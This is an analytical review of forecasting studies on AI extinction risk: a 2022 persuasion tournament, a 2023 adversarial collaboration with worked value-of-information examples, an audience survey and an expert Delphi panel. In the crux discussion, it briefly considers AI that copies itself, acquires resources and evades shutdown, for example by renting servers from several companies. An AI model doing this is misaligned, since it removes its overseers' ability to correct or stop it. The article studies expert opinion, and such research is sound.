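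Scoring participants on how well they predict other people's estimates may favour those whose own estimates are low, so if they score well, that does not by itself show that good forecasters think the risk is low. Suppose that two participants each assume that everyone shares their view. One believes the risk of AI extinction is 20% and the other 0.1%. The true medians are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. If the organisers add up squared errors in probability, the first participant's total is about 0.067 and the second's about 0.0008, some 80 times better. If they compare logarithms instead, so that being wrong by a factor of ten counts the same in either direction, the second participant still wins, but only by a factor of about 1.4. The second participant has shown no insight into other people, and scores better because most of the others also gave low estimates.

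Karger and colleagues found, consistent with this account, that people strongly worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This may have hurt their case, since it's hard to persuade opponents while misjudging where they stand. But they could be wrong about what other participants believed and still be right about AI.

The argument for trusting the good predictors also assumes that people who are good at predicting other people are good at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence of this for short-run questions, but not for questions about 2100. Short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no relation to views on long-run risk, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.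 The sample is also small, since a fifth of 32 AI experts is about six people. The finding gives a worried forecaster reason to check whether she has misread everyone else, but little reason to divide her estimate by four.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Several participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One wrote that the debate in his team was barely above the level of "normal Internet person" and that only about a third of the members joined in. Others recalled careless answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050, which is impossible. A superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He thought discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although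 the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

The timing made this worse, because superforecasters and experts met only after months of work. The exchange that mattered most for persuasion therefore came when people were most tired. One participant noted that this later stage, unlike the first team stage, had no minimum requirement for posting. Another had often changed his views in conversation, but never in a comment thread, and wished throughout that he could set up calls.

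These are the memories of a few volunteers, some of them anonymous, who each saw only part of the tournament. One person, by contrast, found that the best discussions came in the later stages. Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened, and told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. He replied to critics that one can always say participants should have tried harder, and that no earlier study of these risks had got as much work out of experts and superforecasters. But he agreed that he should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

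Limited engagement probably explains part of why forecasts changed so little, but more time alone does not seem to be enough to change them. In the 2023 debates described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and still hardly converged. The institute later decided to survey 100 experts on nuclear risk without a long discussion, because the first and last forecasts in the tournament had been so close.

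Another complaint is that the arguments about AI were poor. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the discussion made no progress. The reply was reasonable, because an expert who defers to a book gives the other side nothing to examine except the author's authority.

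Participants may have relied too heavily on earlier estimates in general. The background material for the AI question listed seven, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others were reluctant to go above Ord's 10% because they saw it as the highest estimate a sensible person could give. Another thought that about an eighth of his group had borrowed a published model of AI risk and put in their own numbers. Karger cited the experts' agreement with earlier surveys of experts in support of the tournament's figures. If these participants were right, that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

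Worried participants expected fast progress, doubted that developers could make AI systems share human values, and thought people would keep deploying them anyway. Skeptics expected progress to slow or regulation to hold back risky systems, and they had more faith in technical solutions. Some added that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from hunting them down. Nearly all of these arguments depend on how institutions and machines will behave decades from now, and neither side had evidence that could settle them.

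Some arguments did change people's minds. The superforecaster who complained about the 59 questions met someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. He pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causes, and the other person came to think the problem might be solvable. But most of the sceptics he met saw recent progress as the latest in a long history of AI hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. These discussions took place in the summer and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

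The makeup of the two groups may matter as much as what they said. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who have built their careers around a danger have usually heard the main arguments against worrying about it. Selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger suspected that the most worried experts had been too busy to join, and three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong. So the gap between all superforecasters and all experts might be larger or smaller than the one in the tournament. Selection is enough to explain why the groups started far apart,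 but it explains why they stayed apart only if the people who joined had unusually settled views, which nobody measured.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Karger thinks this reflects a general belief about whether the world is fragile or resilient. Such a belief would be hard to change with arguments about AI. But he also pointed out that people who expect AI to make weapons and pathogens more dangerous would show the same pattern.

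When starting points differ this much, people may remain far apart even if they reason perfectly. If both groups accepted a new argument and agreed that it tripled the odds of extinction from AI, the experts would go from 6% to 16% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 1.5%. The experts' estimate would still be about 11 times as high, and the gap in percentage points would have almost tripled. The groups would need a great deal of shared evidence to converge, and the tournament supplied little that was new to both.

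The forecasters also had each other's opinions as evidence. A superforecaster at 0.5% who saw only a one-in-ten chance that the experts' 6% was right, and otherwise kept to her own figure, would have raised her forecast to 1.05% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6%). The superforecasters' median fell instead. As a group, they seem to have given the experts' opinion almost no weight beyond the arguments offered for it.

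Each side had reasons to distrust the other. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy, which most of the experts lacked. Extinction by AI would also involve a struggle between machines and governments, and building language models doesn't make someone an expert on that. But the superforecasters earned their record on short-run questions, often with past frequencies to guide them, and many knew about AI only from the news. One participant wondered whether the separate teams in the second stage had increased the mistrust by giving each side an identity to defend. If so, keeping groups apart makes persuasion harder, even though it helps prevent them from copying each other's mistakes.

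Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and done so more freely when no outcome would prove them wrong. They write that this would make the result less puzzling than if participants had been ideal reasoners who updated on the evidence. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

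That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if everyone had been reasoning honestly. A person who thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to find short-run questions on which worried and unworried people disagree, then see who changes their mind once the answers are known. The organisers looked for such questions by comparing the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, but the two groups' median forecasts on the short-run questions were nearly the same.

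## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk

The organisers of the 2022 tournament had failed to find short-run questions that forecasters worried about AI risk answered differently from unworried ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the 22 participants to look for such questions themselves, by working out together what they might learn by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100.

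### Who took part and what they did

The 11 sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for careful reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other group, the organisers looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Several people in this group had strong public forecasting records. The organisers could then test whether the gap between the groups would shrink, and look for its causes.

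The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks, and some chose to work extra hours unpaid. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median worried participant worked 31. Unlike the tournament's prizes, hourly pay gave them no financial reason to be accurate or persuasive.

The sceptics began by reading about AI risk, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind,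 Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The design addressed several complaints from participants in the tournament, who had wanted calls and a focus on cruxes.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four further questions, which the organisers had worded more carefully.

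### Forecasts before and after

The table gives forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Worried, before | Worried, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, so the sceptics showed no clear shift as a group.

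Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Three cited the growing attention to AI risk. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another moved some probability to an AI takeover that fell short of the project's definition of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Judging by these explanations, the debate probably accounts for no more than three of the six changes.

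The strict definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap, but a large gap remained when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The worried group's median forecast was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics thought this about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, partly because they doubted that anything could reach people in remote places.

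### How to measure a crux

A good crux has to matter to the larger forecast, and its answer has to be uncertain. If an event would sharply raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk but she is almost sure it won't happen, she expects to learn little from finding out whether it does. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two requirements in a measure called the value of information.

The researchers ask each participant for three numbers: the probability of catastrophe, P(U); the probability that the crux event happens, P(C); and the probability of catastrophe if it does, P(U|C). From these they calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen, P(U|not C), because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities that the event does and doesn't happen, must average to P(U).

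In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

The next step is to measure how far each answer would move her. The following formula reproduces the project's published figures when the logarithms are to base 10:

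Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D(a, b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithmic score that someone should expect to lose by stating b when the right probability is a. The value of information is therefore the improvement in logarithmic score that Alice expects from learning the answer to the crux. D(0.28, 0.20) is 0.0080 and D(0.157, 0.20) is 0.0027, so the value for her is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

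For comparison, learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, the maximum possible for Alice. Her crux has about 2% of that value. Resolving it would move her forecast by five to six percentage points on average, and she would still be very unsure about 2100. Alice is invented, but her 2% is close to the typical figure for the worried group's best questions.

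A crux is useless if neither answer would change the forecast. FRI's *adversarial collab*, the institute's published data and code for the project, includes a participant called Eve (all the names are aliases), who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% even if that happened.

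### Which cruxes ranked highest

The table shows some of the highest-ranked questions, all of which concern events by about 2030. For each question, it gives the value to the median member of each group, as a share of the maximum possible value.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster from the tournament put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
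| Will top superforecasters give over 90% to a technology able to cause extinction existing by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk? | 0% | 2.43% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 0% | 2.04% |
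| Will experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem? | 0.01% | 1.51% |

(Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this reflects only deference. A sceptic who hears in 2030 that superforecasters have become worried can infer that something alarming has happened. But most sceptics would infer nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds, since they already distrust those researchers' reasoning. One sceptic wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me."

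Some familiar topics were poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. Sometimes the problem was the wording of the question. Both groups cared whether AI systems with very different aims would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, which is called instrumental convergence. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it was uninformative for the median member of either group, and one participant thought such a demonstration would be too easy to produce.

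The rankings come from only 11 people on each side, and for many questions the differences could be due to chance. A person's best crux was more useful than the group's. When the researchers picked the most informative question for each individual, the median share of the maximum was 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

### How much of the gap the best crux would close

An informative question doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. To find questions that might, the researchers calculated how much each one should narrow or widen the gap between every sceptic and every worried participant, 121 pairs in all. They call this measure the value of discrimination.

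The best question on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of the question's two versions was the most unifying crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, about AI writing and releasing better AI without permission, came first for only seven pairs.

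The median pair on this question was Blake, a sceptic who gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and Yael, who gave it 22.9%. Blake saw a 15% chance that evaluators would find the three abilities, and Yael saw a 31.5% chance. If evaluators found them, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If they didn't, Blake would stay near 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

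Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes using the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a 22.2% chance of "yes". The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than at present. On their logarithmic scale, the crux closes 5.35% of the disagreement, which they convert to 1.2 points.

Even this small gain depends on whose probability one uses. Yael's two conditional forecasts, weighted by her 31.5%, average to her present forecast, so she should expect the gap to stay the same. With Blake's 15%, the gap should shrink by almost two points, because Blake thinks Yael's fears will probably go unconfirmed. The 5% is a compromise between Yael's expectation of no convergence and Blake's expectation that most of the change will come from Yael.

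The answers to some questions would widen the disagreement between the groups. Riley, a worried participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Riley saw only a 20% chance that they would. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both expect the researchers not to change their minds, they should expect their disagreement to grow by about 10% on the project's scale.

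In late 2026 the METR question still has four years to run, and the other short-run cruxes resolve at around the same time. A question like this can resolve "yes" early but can't resolve "no" until its deadline, and "no" is the outcome most likely to bring the groups together. Forecasts should still change as time passes without a "yes". If Yael had spread her 31.5% evenly over the period, and no evaluator had reported all three abilities by December 2026, she should then see about a 19% chance of "yes" in the time left, and her forecast of catastrophe should have fallen from 22.9% to about 21.5%.

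A "yes" might not settle much either. An AI could evade deactivation by renting servers from several companies, so that some copies survive when one shuts it down. It could also break into well-guarded computing centres, but that would be far harder. James, a sceptic, objected that a model might have the three abilities only in a weak form, and that the finding would make people work harder on safeguards. Some worried participants partly agreed and said a "yes" would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous behaviour in time.

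### Why the groups still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues used the project to test several explanations for the gap, including that the two sides misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, participants named the best three arguments on each side. Both groups gave arguments familiar from the tournament. Sceptics also stressed that many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. Worried participants also pointed to commercial pressure on developers to be careless. Each group's summary of the other side largely matched what that side had written.

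This is decent evidence against misunderstanding, but it has gaps. The researchers judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. Three of the 11 worried participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the worried group. The researchers call the evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate" fits better.

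The sceptics' unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Critics of the tournament had suspected that superforecasters would worry more once they had met the best arguments. The sceptics in this project read the arguments, questioned specialists and spent 80 hours on the subject, and their median rose by 0.02 points. The project was a weaker test of whether the worried group lacked information, because that group had less assigned reading, fewer sessions with outsiders and less than half the hours.

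Most of the gap would remain even if the two groups agreed about what will happen in the next few years. They did disagree on many such questions. The median forecast for the METR question was 25% among worried participants and 1% among sceptics, and for mandatory testing of AI in the United States it was 80% and 10%. But if evaluators did find the three dangerous abilities, the median worried participant would still put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%.

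The sceptics' low starting forecasts limit how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The researchers also asked about each crux separately, but several surprises at once might move people much more than any single one. The small effects of individual cruxes therefore don't show that events before 2030 will leave the gap unchanged.

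People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Given ten minutes to answer, the median worried participant said that two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise their forecast to 37%. Given an hour, the median answer to a similar question was 17%, which was lower than the forecast if no such incidents occurred. One participant said 90% and another said 6%. Worried forecasters also often expected new policies to change their forecasts very little, yet three lowered their forecasts during the project because of political attention to AI. Stated cruxes are therefore an uncertain guide to what will change people's minds.

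The remaining explanation is a difference in general outlook. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the worried group thought it was the claim that humans would keep living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves. Teshi, a worried participant, noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while people like Teshi multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. With four steps at 60% each, the first method gives a 13% chance of extinction and the second gives a 13% chance of survival.

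Participants drew opposite conclusions about AI risk from the same hypothetical event, in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The worried group split six to five, so a single difference in outlook between the two camps can't fully explain the disagreement.

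Outlook also has the least direct support of the explanations. The researchers inferred it from what people wrote and from the failure of other explanations, rather than measuring it separately. They noticed that sceptics met deadlines more reliably and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part, but they can't tell from a sample of 22 hand-picked people.

### Danger or timing

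The groups' forecasts were much closer in a survey that went beyond extinction and beyond 2100. It covered bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. Some of these outcomes could result from people misusing AI. The table gives the median probability that at least one would occur in each period.

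| Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The bottom row implies that the sceptics saw about a 30% chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, and the worried group about 40%. For harm in this broad sense, the groups disagreed mostly about timing.

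Sceptics and worried participants had similar expectations about when AI would become powerful, giving 90% and 88% chances respectively that by 2100 it would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. Sceptics expected a long delay before AI had much control over the physical world, because important tasks would still need people and capable robots would take longer to build than capable software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group. Worried participants thought AI would speed up its own development and could act through humans and computer networks without robots.

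Timing explains much less of the disagreement about extinction. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the worried group, 4% compared with 2%, that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being. The thousand-year totals combine extinction with disasters that humanity survives, so two people can give the same total with different outcomes in mind. The totals therefore don't show that sceptics expect AI to cause extinction eventually.

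There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, and many participants stressed how speculative their numbers were. The survey is more useful as a description of the sceptics' views. Several of them found their own forecasts alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Persuading scientists and newcomers

The AI forecasters seem to have changed their minds less than scientists in other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about a third of the scientists surveyed said somebody's beliefs had shifted. But that figure comes from 29 scholars who had finished or nearly finished a joint project, out of 87 contacted, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Even among those 29, none said that the results favoured their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their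 opponent hadn't shifted enough.

The scientists had an advantage over the AI forecasters because they could design an experiment together and see the result. One scientist learned that a choice in their own team's analysis had partly caused the conflict with an existing model. The AI forecasters could only exchange arguments, and the best test they could find wouldn't have a result until the end of 2030.

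Arguments alone can change the views of people who haven't heard them before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

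About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The table divides the audience by how much they said they knew about the subject beforehand, leaving out one person who said they knew nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
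|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates moved more. The most natural explanation is that newcomers heard more that was new to them. The figure for self-described experts rests on two people out of ten, which is too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

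The survey fairly records what people answered that evening, but it is poor evidence that the talk had a lasting effect on their views. It had no comparison group or follow-up, and the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing the talk. They asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, so people who were impressed by it might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

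Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. But the students in the Zurich experiment also became more confident after seeing one another's answers, even though their group's average didn't become significantly more accurate. The Harvard audience had heard one speaker's case and a moderator's objections for about an hour, whereas the 2023 sceptics had heard the case for worry from 11 people over eight weeks, after months of argument in the tournament. Most of the events that could still change the sceptics' minds hadn't happened yet.

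## Delphi studies of AI risk

Participants in a Delphi study usually don't meet, whereas the worried and sceptical participants in the 2023 project argued with each other directly. Delphi participants see one another's answers and reasons without names, so senior or famous members have less influence.

### How the rounds work

In the first round of a Delphi study, each expert answers alone and explains her answers. The organisers then summarise the results, usually as a chart of everyone's numbers with a set of anonymous comments. In the second round, the experts read this summary and keep or change their answers. The organisers may repeat the process before reporting the median or mean of the last round.

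Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will contribute to a major cyberattack next year, and they answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 70%. From the comments, the expert at 70% learns that she counted any attack costing at least a million dollars, while the others counted only those costing at least a billion, so she drops to 15%. The expert at 5% reads about an incident she had missed and rises to 10%. These changes come from correcting a misunderstanding and sharing information. But the expert at 20% might also move to 10% just because most of the group is there, and a reader couldn't tell the reason for any of these changes from the numbers alone.

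Organisers of a typical Delphi study seek agreement among the panel. They decide how much agreement counts as consensus, such as 90% of answers within one point of the median, and report which items reached it. Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions with no single correct answer, such as how a government should regulate a technology. Its organisers recruit people with different interests, ask how likely and how desirable each option is, and try to record the full range of positions and the reasons for them. The study can succeed even if the panel ends as divided as it began, as long as the organisers have learned why its members disagree.

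### A study with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks are most severe. The study's three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79%) finished all of them. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and 4% worked at leading AI companies.

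The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, unemployment, weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no safeguards aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

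Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any of ten criteria, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. This definition is far broader than the 2022 tournament's, which required the death of a tenth of humanity, so the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert's expected severity is the sum of the five levels' numbers, each multiplied by the probability she gave that level. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert who assigns 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the five levels, starting with negligible, has an expected severity of 2.55. The table gives the five highest-ranked risks under business as usual.

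| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

("Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, from an AI's own goals or from an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.)

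Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by ten points, to 7%. None of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

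### What the percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average varies. An interval therefore shows how different the average might have been with other experts of the same kind. Even a narrow interval doesn't mean the average is likely to be right, because all the experts could share the same bias.

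The percentages are also means, which a minority of high estimates can pull up. If 80 experts in a hypothetical panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 85%, the mean is 21%, about the same as the figure for weapons and cyberattacks, even though none of them gave an estimate near 21%. The published averages alone don't show whether a typical expert in the real panel gave a figure near the mean.

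The count of 18 risks also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. The study didn't estimate that chance, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level is the sum of the estimates, even if the risks are linked. The five in the table, 13 more at 10% or above and six at 5% or above add up to at least 2.5, so anyone who accepts the panel's averages should expect two or three of these risks to turn catastrophic by late 2030 if nobody adds safeguards.

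It is also hard to decide how much harm to attribute to AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results online, Vasco Grilo, who had analysed the spread of forecasts in the 2022 tournament, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, AI might only have become involved in existing dangers without making the world more dangerous. One of the panel's experts had similarly asked during the study whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only the harm added compared with a world without it. The two readings could give very different answers for fraud or false information, which caused great losses long before AI.

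A heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as if the probability had been measured. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues more carefully describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. But they also argue that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and that argument works only if the estimates are roughly accurate.

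### Did the rounds change anything?

Comparing the first and last rounds would be the most direct way to see what effect the deliberation had. Saeri and colleagues report only the panel's final estimates, not how the estimates or the spread between experts changed from round to round. The online charts described in MIT's *Delphi findings* have a "Change" column, but it compares the two scenarios.

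The study's data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison if the files include each round's answers. They would need to follow the same people throughout, because 58 experts left before the end, which alone could have changed the averages. They would also have to allow for pre-filled answers, because the organisers carried each expert's earlier answers into later rounds to save people time. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that an expert had read the other side's reasons and rejected them, or had clicked through without reading anything.

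Experts may also have had fewer chances to revise their severity estimates than three rounds would allow. The supplement includes samples of the feedback experts received, and labels the vulnerability sample as feedback for rounds 2 and 3 but the severity sample as feedback for round 3 only.

Some experts clearly read the comments. One dismissed other people's argument about the source of bias in AI as "hand-waving". Another was surprised that so few colleagues saw a high risk of toxic content in arts and entertainment, and linked to a news investigation. A Delphi is supposed to produce this kind of exchange, but these comments don't show that anyone was persuaded.

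The feedback could have influenced the experts. In the sample on AI systems with goals of their own, a summary written by a language model appears above the experts' comments and includes the statement that "skepticism dominates" under pragmatic mitigations. Experts could open all 12 comments, but those who read only the summary learned which opinion was most common before they learned the reasons for it, which makes conformity more likely.

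Even with a full record of the rounds, readers could not tell how accurate the estimates are. Researchers could measure accuracy in the laboratory tests of Delphi because they already knew the right answers.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes. Their expected severity scores clustered around the middle level, "substantial", but the probabilities they gave to catastrophe differed sharply. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no past frequencies to consult, than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime. They write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

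The comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals show why another round might not help. One expert expected that by 2030 leading models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which would allow sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought AI has no goals, so any harm comes from human values built into the model. Events could confirm or refute the first claim, but the second is partly a view about what counts as a goal, so the two experts could agree on every forecast of ability and still give different answers.

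The experts agreed more when rating who would suffer from each risk and who should deal with it. They judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility. On the five-point vulnerability scale, 81% of the items with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The definition of consensus may account for part of this difference. Besides meeting the 90% rule, an item needed more than 60% of experts to choose the median itself (the supplement gives 50%). Because 5 is the top of the scale, it can be the median only if at least half of the experts chose it, while 3 can be the median with fewer. However, the 90% rule is harder to meet when the median is 5, because only answers of 4 and 5 count.

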